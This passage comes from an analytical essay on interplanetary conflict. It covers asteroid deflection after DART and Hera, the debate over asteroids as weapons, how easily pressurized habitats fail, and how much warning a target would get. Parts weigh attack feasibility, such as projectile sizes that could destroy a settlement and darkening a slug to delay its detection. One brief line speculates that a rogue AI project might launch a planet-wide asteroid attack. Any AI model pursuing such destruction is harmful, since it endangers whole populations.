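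The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since reached the pair, and its team presented the first findings on 25 November 2026. Scientists had debated whether Dimorphos would have a crater, a new shape or no visible change. Patrick Michel, who leads the mission's science, said the answer was "all three at once", according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). A crater as wide as the asteroid has flattened the side that DART struck, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022. The asteroid is also tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting in the system. Michael Kueppers, Hera's mission scientist, told Reuters it was surprising that the crater was so large when the far side appeared unaltered, according to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*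 (2026).

These early images have a resolution of about three metres per pixel. Hera's team still has to measure the crater and determine the asteroid's shape and mass. Knowing the mass would narrow the range for β, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) explains. Hera was due to come within 13 km in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027, one with a radar to study the asteroid's interior.

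An attacker who struck an asteroid to change its course might then struggle to land equipment to correct the result, because the asteroid could be spinning unpredictably inside a cloud of boulders. This is an inference from one loosely built asteroid. A solid iron body might behave differently, and a slow, gentle push would avoid the problem.

DART barely altered the path of Didymos and Dimorphos around the Sun. According to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025), the enhancement factor for this change cannot exceed the one for Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos, since some debris may stay trapped between the two bodies. A rough calculation from their sizes then gives a velocity change of 6 to 32 micrometres per second, which would shift the pair by 6 to 30 km in ten years, compared with Earth's radius of 6,371 km. Before the impact, *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the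 Didymos System* (2022) reported that DART could not put the asteroids on a collision course with Earth.

### Slow, scarce and conspicuous

Preston and colleagues considered asteroids as a deterrent for a country without nuclear weapons. Their main objection is that, even with good preparation, months would pass between the decision to attack and the impact, during which the opponent might force the attacker to call it off. The threat would also be hard to believe, because a government would have to convince others that it would carry out an irreversible act of destruction despite months of second thoughts, recriminations and political change. They concede that a rock already on its way has a certain inevitability, and that a culture with long-held grudges might easily keep its resolve for a few months.

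An attacker could shorten the wait by moving suitable asteroids into convenient orbits years beforehand. But its neighbours would then have years to notice and object, and could reasonably treat the preparations themselves as a threat.

Critics disagree about how often a suitable asteroid comes along. According to Preston and colleagues, asteroids pass within the Moon's distance of Earth about 3,600 times as often as they hit it, because the Moon is some 60 Earth radii away and the target area grows with the square of the distance. They conclude that opportunities might come weeks or months apart. Al Globus, a space settlement advocate who reviewed Deudney's book in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, thinks an attacker might wait hundreds of years for the chance to hit a particular target with a large asteroid. Both estimates can be right because they concern asteroids of different sizes.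 Multiplying the natural impact rate by 3,600 gives about one pass a year for bodies of 100 metres or more, but less than one a century for bodies of a kilometre.

An asteroid can be a fairly quick weapon or one that takes fairly little effort to redirect, but it is hard to see how it could be both. Preston and colleagues estimate that an asteroid due to pass halfway between Earth and the Moon would need a delta-v of at least several tens of metres per second. For a 100-metre asteroid, a delta-v of 30 m/s takes several thousand times the push that DART gave Dimorphos. By the drift rule, an attacker with ten years would need only 20 cm/s, or roughly 15 to 35 times DART's push.

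Preston and colleagues at RAND compared the cost of asteroid weapons with that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for about $20 billion in 1996 prices. Asteroid weapons would need transport and industry in space on the scale of a proposed solar power system, which one 1977 estimate put at about $254 billion in 1999 prices. They concluded that asteroid weapons would probably remain "safely in the realm of science fiction" because cheaper and faster weapons of mass destruction existed.

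Globus adds that any sensible program to protect Earth would track all the large asteroids near Earth's orbit and many of the smaller ones, and so would detect it if somebody moved one. A spy in the tracking organization might hide the change, so he suggests having several independent ones. He argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide and steer, and that a user can limit the damage they do. He also doubts that anyone could get several asteroids to arrive together.

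Founders Pledge also concludes, on more strategic grounds, that asteroids would make poor weapons. An asteroid would kill an attacker's friends along with its enemies, ruin territory the attacker might want to capture, and work only once. Even at 240,000 miles per hour, the speed of a very fast asteroid, it would take over 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, giving the target time to deflect it. A civilization able to speed up asteroids could instead put the energy into lasers, which can fire repeatedly and whose beams travel at the speed of light. Terrorists or cults seeking to kill as many people as possible would find a contagious pathogen much cheaper.

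Founders Pledge acknowledges that the weakest point in its report is the assumption that armed forces want only weapons with a clear military use. The Soviet Union, for example, built "strategic" biological weapons of doubtful value. Founders Pledge also considers whether hackers could take over a deflection mission. It thinks they could more easily disable the mission, leaving a dangerous asteroid on its natural course, than cause an impact with a system designed to prevent one.

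### What settlement would change

Deudney accepts much of this for attacks by one group on Earth against another. Such an attack would be indirectly suicidal because of the damage to the climate, and he thinks its military appeal is probably quite low. He warns about what happens once people live beyond Earth.

Deudney expects independent settlements to quarrel over resources and favourable positions, as states do, and notes that analysts already plan for conflicts over icy craters on the Moon. He argues that settlers would diverge biologically over time, helped by genetic engineering, until wars between worlds became wars between species. Settlements run by AI might also be among the parties, according to Founders Pledge's summary of his book. A party on Mars would not suffer from a ruined climate on Earth, so fear of harming itself would no longer restrain it. Deudney also thinks Earth's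 deep gravity well would put the planet at a disadvantage.

Globus replies that space contains so much energy and material that wars over resources should become obsolete, and that people in fragile habitats have good reason to avoid provocations. He fairly criticizes Deudney for never quantifying anything. But his own forecast of peaceful settlers is no better supported, since both men are arguing about societies that do not exist. Globus admits that nobody can tell whether settlement would make war more or less likely.

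Deudney and Globus disagree about whether space industry would develop the skills to aim an asteroid. Deudney expects miners and builders to move asteroids routinely and very precisely. Globus concedes that such an industry would someday make targeting practical, but he thinks a factory would more likely go to the asteroid and ship only refined products. He is probably right about metals, because nobody would pay to move millions of tonnes of waste rock. His reasoning is weaker for bulk material. The MIT colony design of 1976 required about a million tonnes of lunar ore, close to the mass of a 100-metre asteroid. Builders who wanted that much rock for structures and radiation shielding might well move the whole asteroid.

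Whichever of them is right about mining, RAND's objection about cost is much weaker in a settled solar system. According to RAND's study, an asteroid weapon program would be hard to conceal unless it were part of a large civil program that needed similar equipment, and there would be many such programs.

The objection that asteroids are indiscriminate also applies poorly to settlements, since a ten-metre body could destroy one settlement on Ceres and leave the others standing. Bodies this small would also be harder to track. Deudney estimates that the inner solar system has about 300,000 asteroids the size of the Tunguska object, almost all of them undiscovered, and there are far more ten-metre ones. Globus's catalogue of every dangerous rock is plausible for Earth and large asteroids, but much less so for small ones near a distant settlement.

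Aiming at a settlement is even harder, however, because a dome or a free-flying habitat is a far smaller target than a planet, and Globus observes that an orbiting settlement might move. The delay also remains a problem. Founders Pledge grants that space settlement could raise the risk, but still thinks asteroid weapons are unlikely because better weapons would exist by then. It also doubts that politics would divide along planetary lines. Earth might stay divided, and an enemy of one country might have friends in another or want the planet's resources intact.

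A settlement has more reason to worry about smaller projectiles, which an enemy can steer all the way, than about an asteroid aimed years in advance. Asteroids better suit an attacker who wants to devastate a whole planet, has time, and does not care who dies. A rogue AI project could conceivably fit that description, since a machine might be willing to wait and might not need a living planet, but this is speculation about motives, unsupported by evidence.

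### Partial deflection, treaties and joint control

Even an honest attempt to deflect an asteroid can turn into something like an attack. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the centre of Earth, and a mission tries to push it just past the edge. If the mission delivers only half of the intended push, the asteroid still hits, but about 3,300 km from the original impact point, ignoring Earth's gravity and rotation. That is farther than from Paris to Moscow. People who had been safe would die because of somebody else's decision, and survivors might not believe that the failure was an accident. The choice of direction is also political, because it determines which countries are put at risk as the impact point moves across the planet.

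The law offers limited guidance on asteroid weapons. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in space. It also requires states to use celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes and not to test weapons on them. A state that sent an asteroid towards a city would surely violate the spirit of the article, but the treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction or mention asteroids. Article IV would also be an obstacle to keeping nuclear explosives in space to deflect a natural threat. Since the treaty binds only the states that have joined it, a settlement that declared independence would have to join separately.

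Deudney wants all the leading spacefaring states to test asteroid redirection together, and has proposed that an international consortium take charge of planetary defense. DART and Hera were partly joint. NASA carried out the impact alone, and Europe, with contributions from Japan, is now studying the result. Founders Pledge lists further options, including shared data on the exact paths of deflected asteroids, a minimum distance from Earth for mining companies that move asteroids, and a procedure for reporting accidents, modelled on Cold War rules for naval encounters. It would not fund any of these itself because it prefers to fund general work on arms control rather than work on one unlikely weapon.

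One item on its list, a ban on highly manoeuvrable deflection systems, bears on Jervis's question of whether observers can tell offense from defense. Only an attacker would need to make repeated fine corrections as the asteroid approached. If Mars and Ceres agreed to announce every asteroid they moved and to carry each other's instruments, an unannounced correction would be a warning sign. The agreement would be simple to monitor if they moved one asteroid in a generation, but if their builders moved hundreds every year, inspectors would have to pick out the hostile correction from thousands of ordinary ones.

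## How easily can a pressurized habitat be destroyed?

A pressurized habitat can fail by losing its air, by breaking up, or by losing the power, cooling or life support that keeps people alive inside an intact hull. These failures take very different amounts of force to cause and leave very different amounts of time to respond. Machines that need no air could still break up or lose power or cooling.

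### How fast the air escapes

Air leaking into a vacuum reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest part of the hole and cannot go faster there, however low the pressure outside. In room-temperature air that speed is about 343 m/s. But the air thins and cools as it speeds up, so each square metre of hole drains only about 200 cubic metres of cabin air per second. As the pressure drops, the leak slows in proportion, which gives

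$$p(t) = p_0\,e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{V}{A \times 200\ \text{m/s}}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting pressure, $V$ the habitat's volume and $A$ the area of the hole. After a time $\tau$ the pressure has fallen to 37 percent of its starting value.

| Volume | Hole | Time for pressure to fall to 37 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m³, about the size of the International Space Station | 1 cm² | 14 hours |
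| 1,000 m³ | 100 cm² | 8 minutes |
| 69 million m³, the Stanford torus | 1 m² | 4 days |

The Stanford torus, designed in NASA's summer 1975 study *Space Settlements*, is a rotating ring for 10,000 people. The ring has a radius of 830 metres, and its living tube is 130 metres across.

Real leaks are somewhat slower, because the stream of air narrows as it passes through a hole. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, accounts for this and calculates 20 hours and 12 minutes, respectively, for the two small cases. But people would be in danger well before the pressure fell to 37 percent of its initial value. In a habitat that starts at sea-level pressure, that is only slightly more than the pressure on the summit of Everest. With the 100 cm² hole, a fifth of the pressure would be gone in two to three minutes. Turyshev concludes that the occupants must detect the leak, isolate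 it and reach an independent refuge within that time, since no repair could be fast enough.

*A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 study by MIT students and staff, considers a larger accident, in which a projectile hits the joint between four hull plates and opens a hole of 4 m². The study estimates that people would begin to suffer from lack of oxygen after 40 minutes, when the pressure had fallen to 69 percent of its initial value. The formula above gives 56 minutes for a hull of about 7.3 million m³, or 41 minutes if the air cools as it expands, as the study assumes. The study judges this to be enough time to find the leak, move people into pressure-tight shelters and send a team to patch the hole from inside.

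A repair team could realistically patch a small hole. The escaping air moves gently a few hole-widths away, so the team could approach, according to a meteoroid appendix to the NASA study, which the National Space Society (NSS) has republished as *Meteoroids and Space Habitats*. *Space station integrated wall design and penetration damage control* describes tools that engineers have developed and tested for repairing a punctured wall from inside.

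### Why a large hull can still tear

A large habitat is well protected against punctures because it holds so much air, while a given projectile makes a hole of about the same size in any hull. It has no such advantage against tearing. The stress in the wall of a pressurized tube is

$$\sigma = \frac{p\,r}{h}$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $r$ the tube's radius and $h$ the thickness of the wall. Designers of a wider tube have to thicken the wall, and to save metal they will let the stress approach the same limit as in a narrow one. The torus has a skin 2.1 cm thick and holds air at half an atmosphere, which puts the skin under about 157 megapascals (MPa) of stress, before counting the load from rotation.

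A crack in stressed metal is stable while it is short and runs by itself once it passes a critical length. For a simple flat plate, this length is

$$\ell = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is the toughness of the metal. For a common aircraft aluminium alloy, $K$ is about 30 MPa√m, so the critical length in the torus would be a little over 2 cm. An alloy twice as tough would tolerate a crack four times as long. This is a rough estimate for an unreinforced skin, but it shows that a hole too small to matter as a leak could still start a fatal tear.

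Good design can stop the tear. The MIT group required that the failure of one section must not endanger the whole colony, and that a cracked section should leak detectably before it broke. A failed panel passes its load to its neighbours, so each panel had to be able to carry twice its normal load. That margin covers the accidental loss of a panel, but an attacker could exceed it by breaking several adjacent panels at once.

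*Colonies in Space* (Heppenheimer 1977), a popular account of these designs, describes a fictional impact in which a rock thirty feet wide hits the torus at three miles per second, breaks apart inside and tears a hole 300 feet wide in the far wall. Within a minute there is too little air to breathe. The leak formula supports this timing, because a hole that wide would leave the torus with 37 percent of its air after about 53 seconds. The rock is nearly the same size as the ten-metre asteroid that could destroy a settlement on Ceres.

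### Natural meteoroids and aimed projectiles

Heppenheimer told the story to dismiss it. He expected a quarter-inch pebble to hit the colony and break a window panel every three years, a two-inch rock to hit every 7,000 years, and a one-ton boulder every 250 million years. The MIT group estimated that a much smaller hull would be hit once in 60 years by a meteoroid of about 1.6 grams, a figure republished by the Space Studies Institute (SSI). NASA's appendix likewise finds "little danger to kilometer-sized habitats".

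The appendix also lists the damage by mass, assuming meteoroids that travel at 40 km/s:

- A 1-gram meteoroid breaks a window panel, and the air leaks out at 1 percent per hour. In the torus, that rate corresponds to a hole of about 1 m², as in the third case above.
- A 100-gram meteoroid brings the pressure down to 40 percent of an atmosphere in ten hours. In the torus this would take a hole of several square metres, although the crater itself is only 9 cm wide, so most of the opening would have to come from broken panels.
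- A one-tonne meteoroid does "major structural damage". It releases the energy of about 200 tonnes of TNT, and its blast is severe out to 230 metres, farther than the width of the tube.

These studies are reassuring only because meteoroids are not aimed. Heppenheimer considered a transport system that would scatter rock pellets of "just the right size" to puncture a hull, and found that about ten quadrillion of them would have to be loose in space to hit the colony once a decade, though an attacker who could aim would need only one.

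Speed is the attacker's main difficulty. At 5 km/s, a projectile has to weigh 64 tonnes to match the energy of NASA's one-tonne meteoroid. A one-tonne slug from a mass driver would carry as much energy at that speed as a 16-kilogram meteoroid, enough to cause something between a serious leak and structural damage. Several slugs might do more damage than their combined energy suggests. According to NASA's appendix, a series of hits from a dense meteor shower could "initiate a chain of failures otherwise impossible".

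### Radiation shielding as armour

Every long-lived habitat needs protection from cosmic rays, and the simplest protection is mass. The torus described in the NASA study's chapter on alternative designs has a shield of 4.5 tonnes of lunar material per square metre. The shield weighs 9.9 million tonnes, 66 times as much as the structure inside.

This shield would also stop many projectiles. As a rule, a projectile slows sharply once it has pushed aside its own mass, and a ten-kilogram stone would have to get through 14 times its own mass. A one-tonne stone would meet about three times its mass and probably break up, though its fragments could still damage the hull. A one-tonne tungsten ball is narrower than the stone and would meet only three quarters of its mass, so it would probably get through. An attacker could therefore defeat the shield with larger or denser projectiles, but small ones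 would be wasted. The defender doesn't have to add anything for this protection, because the habitat needs the shield anyway.

The same shield creates a weakness. It is too heavy to rotate with the torus, so in the study's design it stays nearly still while the tube moves past at 87 m/s, only a metre or two away. The study group thought that keeping the two aligned would not be difficult in principle, but did not work out how. A one-tonne slug that hit the shield at 5 km/s and lodged there would push the whole shield sideways at about half a millimetre per second, enough to close a 1.8-metre gap in an hour. Modest thrusters could correct this drift, so the torus would survive as long as they had power and somebody was controlling them.

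### Compartments and separate habitats

The MIT group first designed a single-walled hull, but reconsidered because a large leak would disrupt the whole colony and be hard to repair. Its later design has two hulls with compartments between them. The main living space is 3,030 times as large as the largest compartment, so a projectile that pierced only the outer hull would release a tiny fraction of the air. A drop in one compartment's pressure would also show where the damage was.

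Dividing the living space itself is harder. NASA's comparison of shapes rates it "easy, optional" for the torus and difficult for a sphere or cylinder. "Easy" seems optimistic, because if one segment lost its air, the bulkhead next to it would have to hold back half an atmosphere across the full width of the tube, a force equal to the weight of nearly 70,000 tonnes on Earth. Each segment would also empty faster than an undivided torus. With ten segments, Heppenheimer's 300-foot hole would drain one in about five seconds, but the other nine tenths of the population might survive.

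People could instead build many small habitats. The NASA study considered 25 separate pairs of connected spheres with the same total living area as the torus. Together they would need about 75,000 tonnes of structure, half as much as the torus, and would need as much shielding as the torus. The study group still preferred the torus, largely because it would feel more spacious and be easier to move around in. That choice makes sense if meteoroids are the only danger, but settlers who expected an attack would have reason to choose the spheres, since an enemy would have to hit 25 targets instead of one.

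### Power, cooling and spare parts

Small impacts have disabled crewed spacecraft without letting out any air. In December 2022 a Soyuz capsule, MS-22, lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimetre wide while docked at the International Space Station. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a micrometeoroid. The cabin could have overheated during a normal return, so Roscosmos sent up an empty replacement, and the crew stayed for just over a year instead of six months. In November 2025 the China Manned Space Agency found fine cracks in a window of the Shenzhou-20 return capsule and suspected space debris. The crew went home in the next crew's capsule, which left that crew with no safe way back until another capsule arrived.

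One failure in a habitat can lead to another. In 1997 a cargo ship hit the Russian station Mir and punctured its Spektr module. The crew disconnected the cables that ran through the hatch and sealed the module off, which saved the station's air but cut off the power from Spektr's solar panels.

Roscosmos and the Chinese agency each sent a replacement within a few months. A settlement on Mars could not expect help from Earth that quickly, because good launch opportunities come about every 26 months. How long it could wait would depend on its stores and on what it could make. For a settlement of 1,000 people, Turyshev estimates that a 30-day reserve of oxygen weighs about 25 tonnes and a 180-day reserve of dry food 112 tonnes. He also estimates that the settlement would need about 1,800 tonnes of new equipment a year to replace worn equipment and grow by 1 percent annually.

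Local factories would reduce this dependence but not end it. In Turyshev's example, a plant that makes 100 tonnes of products a year still needs 16 tonnes of imported materials and parts. Total tonnage can also be misleading, because a settlement with plenty of structural metal may still fail if it lacks one sensor or catalyst. An attacker who knew which parts had no local substitute could do more harm with a small, accurate hit on those parts than with a much larger hit on the hull.

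Solar panels and radiators are the most obvious targets because they have to face open space and so cannot be buried. Repeated damage also adds up. Turyshev calculates that if a wastewater plant is out of action for ten days in every 35, it needs 1.4 times its normal capacity to catch up in the remaining 25. He was considering ordinary breakdowns, but the same calculation would apply to repeated attacks.

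If the equipment that removes carbon dioxide fails, a larger habitat gives its occupants more time, provided it has more volume per person. Each person breathes out about a kilogram of the gas a day. Ten people in 1,000 m³ would raise it to one percent of an atmosphere, a level at which headaches may begin, in less than two days. In the torus, which has 6,900 m³ per person, this would take about four months.

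### Free space, buried bases and Earth

| | Free-space habitat | Buried lunar or Martian base | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of air** | Minutes to days, depending on the hole and the volume | The same once something pierces the hull, but soil stops small projectiles | No hull to puncture |
| **Structural break-up** | Cracks can spread through a hull under tension, and rotation adds to the load | The impact has to dig or shake its way down to the base | Damage is local, except from a very large asteroid |
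| **Loss of power, cooling or life support** | Panels and radiators exposed, and nearly all materials come from elsewhere | Panels and radiators exposed, but soil and sometimes ice are close by | Air needs no machinery, and food and industry are spread across the planet |

Burying a base takes a lot of digging but little freight. Turyshev calculates that on Mars, 6.3 tonnes of soil per square metre, a layer about four metres deep, would reduce cosmic radiation to his target level. Covering the living and working space of 1,000 people would take 157,000 tonnes of soil, which could be moved in a little over four years at 100 tonnes a day. An impact crater is typically at least ten times as wide as the projectile and about a fifth as deep as it is wide. A one-metre stone would therefore dig only about two metres down and might leave such a base intact, while a ten-metre stone would dig about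 20 metres down and destroy it.

The weight of the soil can also be dangerous. On Mars, it would press on the roof with nearly a quarter of Earth's atmospheric pressure. If the builders relied on the air inside to help hold the roof up, a leak could make the roof collapse.

People on Mars or the Moon would have to bury their homes to block radiation anyway, which weakens the worry that a neighbour would see new shelters on Mars as preparation for war. Adding shielding mass to a free-space habitat is harder, though the habitat might be able to move out of a projectile's path with enough warning.

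### Does fragility make settlers cautious or easy to coerce?

Globus argues in The Space Review that people in fragile habitats have good reason to avoid provocations. Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has a stronger version of this argument. According to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*, a large enough hole in a dome could kill thousands, so settlements might keep the peace through mutual assured destruction. An Inverse article that draws on Cockell calls this kind of destruction "baked into orbital relations".

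In *The lethality of interplanetary warfare*, Crawford and Baxter (2015) also think that a war between worlds would be catastrophic, and that a colony's war of independence could threaten the survival of the human species. But they conclude that people must create a political framework to protect the colonies' freedom without war. Such a framework would be much less urgent if the fragility of habitats were enough to keep everyone careful.

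*An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty* (Cockell, 2008) argues that people's heavy dependence on one another in a lethal environment provides "mechanisms for exerting substantial control". Cockell (2022) asks what freedom anyone can have on the Moon or Mars if somebody else controls the oxygen. He considers centralized power inevitable there because anarchy would end in disaster. *Disobedience in Outer Space* argues that rebels who turn to violence could destroy the equipment that keeps everyone alive, themselves included. It recommends a free press and open debate as safer outlets, and habitats built to limit the damage if violence breaks out anyway.

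Cockell writes mainly about rulers and subjects inside a settlement, but an outside power could use the same dependence. A supplier on Earth, for example, could stop sending catalysts to Mars. Withholding supplies is a more believable threat than destroying a dome, because the supplier can begin gradually, stop when it gets what it wants, and avoid killing the people whose cooperation it seeks.

A fragile settlement can be both cautious and easy to coerce. How easy depends largely on whether its opponent is equally fragile. If settlers on Mars and Ceres both live under thin domes, each group has reason to be careful with the other. If the Mars settlers live deep underground and make their own spare parts while the Ceres settlers do neither, only the Ceres settlers have to be careful, and the Mars settlers can exploit that.

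Vulnerability would be especially unequal between Earth and a small settlement. Nautilus counts Earth as vulnerable because its strong gravity speeds up falling objects. That matters for large asteroids, but a one-tonne slug would release the energy of less than a tonne of TNT at Earth's surface. A few such slugs might kill everyone in a small dome. Earth could therefore threaten a settlement's survival for a tiny fraction of what the settlement would have to spend to threaten Earth's.

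Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, proposes that every colony belong to an interplanetary federation from its founding, with guaranteed rights that local rulers would find hard to overturn. He cites the United States, where federation largely prevented wars between the states, and acknowledges the Civil War as the exception. This precedent is weaker for habitats. The Confederacy could fight for four years because its people had their own air, water and farmland. A settlement in a dispute with its federation might hold out only as long as its oxygen reserve and spare parts last.

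## Would the target have time to see and stop an attack?

An attack begins with preparation and a launch. While the weapon travels to its target, the defender has to notice it, work out where it is going, decide what to do, and either stop it or get out of its way. The distances are so great that the crossing usually takes weeks or months, but the defender may have far less time to respond because somebody has to notice the weapon first.

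### Preparation and launch

Founders Pledge gets its flight time of 24 days by dividing the average distance between Earth and Mars, about 225 million km, by 107 km/s:

$$t = \frac{225{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}}{107\ \text{km/s}} \approx 2.1\ \text{million seconds} \approx 24\ \text{days}$$

This is close to the shortest plausible time for a rock. The speed is that of the asteroid 2021 PH27, which moves that fast only when nearest the Sun, well inside Mercury's orbit. An attacker on Mars would have to supply most of that speed. At 20 km/s the same distance takes 130 days, and at 5 km/s it takes 17 months. Real paths curve around the Sun and are longer.

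A defender who misses the launch has less time to respond. Rocket exhaust is hot and bright, so anyone who watches a rival's launch sites continuously should notice it, unless the rocket leaves from the side facing away from them. A mass driver produces no exhaust, and one that fires every two minutes launches 720 loads a day. Observers would have to track all of them to find the one on a hostile course.

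A scheduled freighter would be harder still to recognize as a weapon. Suppose it approaches at 5 km/s and should brake at 3 m/s², about a third of Earth's gravity. It has to start braking 28 minutes before arrival. If it doesn't, it covers the remaining distance in half that time, so the settlement has 14 minutes to respond after the ship fails to brake. Settlements could require ships to aim well to one side until they have slowed down, so that a ship that fails to brake misses.

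### How far away astronomers can find a projectile

A telescope that relies on reflected sunlight can detect only objects above a certain size, and that size grows with distance. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope*, give the smallest detectable diameter, in metres, as

$$D_{\min} = \frac{1.329\times10^{6}}{\sqrt{p}}\;10^{-0.2m}\;\frac{r\,\Delta}{\sqrt{\Phi}}$$

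where $p$ is the fraction of light the object reflects, $m$ is the faintest magnitude the telescope can record, and $\Phi$ is 1 for a fully lit object and smaller otherwise. The object's distances from the Sun, $r$, and from the telescope, $\Delta$, are in astronomical units (au), the average distance between Earth and the Sun.

With a magnitude limit of 25 and an object that reflects 14 percent of the light, the formula gives these best cases:

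| Projectile | Near Earth, at 20 km/s | Near Ceres, at 5 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-metre stone | 42 million km, or 24 days before impact | 15 million km, or 35 days |
| One-tonne stone slug, 0.9 m wide | 3.9 million km, or 2.2 days | 1.4 million km, or 3.2 days |
| One-tonne tungsten ball, 0.46 m wide | 1.9 million km, or 1.1 days | 0.7 million km, or 1.6 days |

Ceres gets less than a fifth as much sunlight as Earth, so the same telescope detects projectiles at shorter distances there. Only the projectile's lower speed makes up for this. An attacker who blackened a slug until it reflected 2 percent of sunlight would cut these detection distances by a factor of 2.6. But the black surface would absorb sunlight and re-emit it as heat, which an infrared telescope could detect.

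### What asteroid surveys find today

Astronomers have had less warning of natural impactors than the formula suggests. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (Chow, Jurić and colleagues, 2026) lists the 11 asteroids that, as of the start of 2026, astronomers had found before they hit Earth. All were less than about six metres wide, and the warning ranged from under two hours to 21 hours. *Newsletter July 2026*, from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, confirms a twelfth.

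Astronomers have found a much larger share of the large near-Earth asteroids than of the small ones. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known asteroids wider than a kilometre, with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 wider than 140 metres, with about 14,000 left to find. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* estimates that astronomers have found only 30 percent of near-Earth asteroids between 100 and 300 metres wide.

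The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should improve these figures. Its ten-year survey began on 29 June 2026, according to *Survey Progress*, and will cover the southern sky every few nights. The observatory reports that it had already found more than 11,000 new asteroids, including 33 near-Earth objects, in a month and a half of early observations. In *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors*, Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues (2026) simulated how well it would detect 17,424 hypothetical asteroids on course to hit Earth during the survey.

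| Diameter | Found before impact | Median warning for those found |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 10.5% | 12 days |
| 20–50 m | 26.8% | 3 weeks |
| 50–140 m | 50.3% | 3.5 months |
| Over 140 m | 79.7% | 3.3 years |

The last row rests on only 59 simulated asteroids. Almost every asteroid passed through the telescope's field of view at some point, but Rubin's software normally counts an object as discovered only after matching at least two detections a night on three nights within 15 days. Astronomers missed most of the small asteroids because they were too faint, and most of the large ones because they never produced that pattern. A projectile that changed course between nights might not produce it either, and its detections would then look unrelated.

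Cheng and colleagues also simulated a survey modelled on the planned Argus Array, which would photograph the whole visible sky about once a minute but record only much brighter objects. The simulated survey found 61 percent of the asteroids over 140 metres and 0.2 percent of those between 10 and 20 metres, so frequent imaging does not help much when objects are too faint.

A one-tonne slug is the size of the smallest natural impactors. Chow and colleagues took 343 that American satellites had recorded as fireballs and calculated which Rubin could have found. They expect it to find one or two a year, about 4 percent of those at least a metre wide, with a median warning of 1.6 days. *Simulated LSST Observations of Real Metre-scale Imminent Impactors* (2026) predicts only about eight in ten years, but with about four days' warning. The estimates probably differ partly because Chow and colleagues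 also counted fast objects that astronomers could identify from streaks in a single night. On either estimate, Rubin would miss nearly all projectiles of this size. A settlement that feared a particular neighbour could do better by constantly watching the likely approaches.

### Attacks from the Sun's direction

Ground-based telescopes cannot search close to the Sun. The 20-metre asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 came from that direction at more than 18 km/s and was not detected beforehand, according to ESA's *NEOMIR*. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, partly to search this region. JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) reported in May that the telescope was being assembled and tested and would launch no earlier than September 2027.

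The European Space Agency plans a second one, NEOMIR, about 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun. ESA's *NEOMIR mission patch* (2025) sets a goal of finding objects over 20 metres at least three weeks before impact. *NEOMIR* (Conversi, Licandro and colleagues, 2024) gave a possible launch date in the early 2030s, when the mission was still in early study. Universe Today's *ESA is building an early warning system for dangerous asteroids* gives a warning time of three days in the worst case, when an asteroid is first visible as it passes the telescope. That looks too long, because an asteroid as fast as Chelyabinsk's would cover the remaining 1.5 million km in about a day, and a projectile at 107 km/s would cover it in four hours.

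Telescopes on the Moon could also look closer to the Sun. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) estimates that they would add four to five days of warning for a 30-metre asteroid and about nine days for a 140-metre one, if both were moving at 20 km/s.

The Sun's glare is a greater problem for settlements farther out. Seen from Ceres, Earth is never more than about 24 degrees from the Sun and Mars never more than about 40, so a direct attack from either would start on the sunward side of the sky. But Ceres has no air to scatter sunlight, so a good sunshade would solve much of the problem.

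### Tracking and the decision to act

A single sighting gives little idea of where an object will hit. If a telescope measures direction to within a tenth of an arcsecond, the position of an object 15 million km away is uncertain by 7 km, several times the width of a large habitat. Astronomers reduce this uncertainty with repeated observations, a second telescope far from the first, or old images in which they had overlooked the object. An error of 1 cm/s in the measured speed still moves the predicted position by almost 9 km after ten days.

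The settlement may therefore have to act before it knows whether the object will hit. It could waste an interceptor on a harmless rock or destroy a neighbour's crewed ship by mistake. If it asks the neighbour for an explanation, the object keeps approaching while the settlement waits for an answer. Computers could decide faster under rules agreed beforehand, but an error in those rules might start a fight before anyone could step in.

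### Why early action is cheap

When only days remain, a projectile's path is nearly straight, and a sideways push of $\Delta v$ moves it by $\Delta v$ multiplied by the time left. To move it by 10 km, a defender needs

$$\Delta v = \frac{10\ \text{km}}{t}$$

| Time left | Push needed |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.2 cm/s |
| 1 day | 12 cm/s |
| 1 hour | 2.8 m/s |
| 10 minutes | 17 m/s |

A 1.5 kg interceptor hitting a ten-metre, 1,300-tonne stone from the side at 10 km/s would be enough to make it miss if it struck ten days before the stone was due to arrive, even if debris thrown off by the impact added no extra push. Ten minutes before arrival, the interceptor would have to weigh 2.2 tonnes, and the impact would shatter the stone.

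A habitat's small size makes it hard to hit and also easier to protect. Shifting an asteroid's aim point from the centre of Earth to its edge in ten days takes a push of 7.4 m/s, more than 600 times the push needed to shift it 10 km off a habitat in the same time.

However, an interceptor has to reach the projectile first. If it flies straight out at speed $u$ towards a projectile approaching at speed $v$, and $T$ is the warning time when it leaves, then the time left when they meet is

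$$t = T\,\frac{u}{u+v}$$

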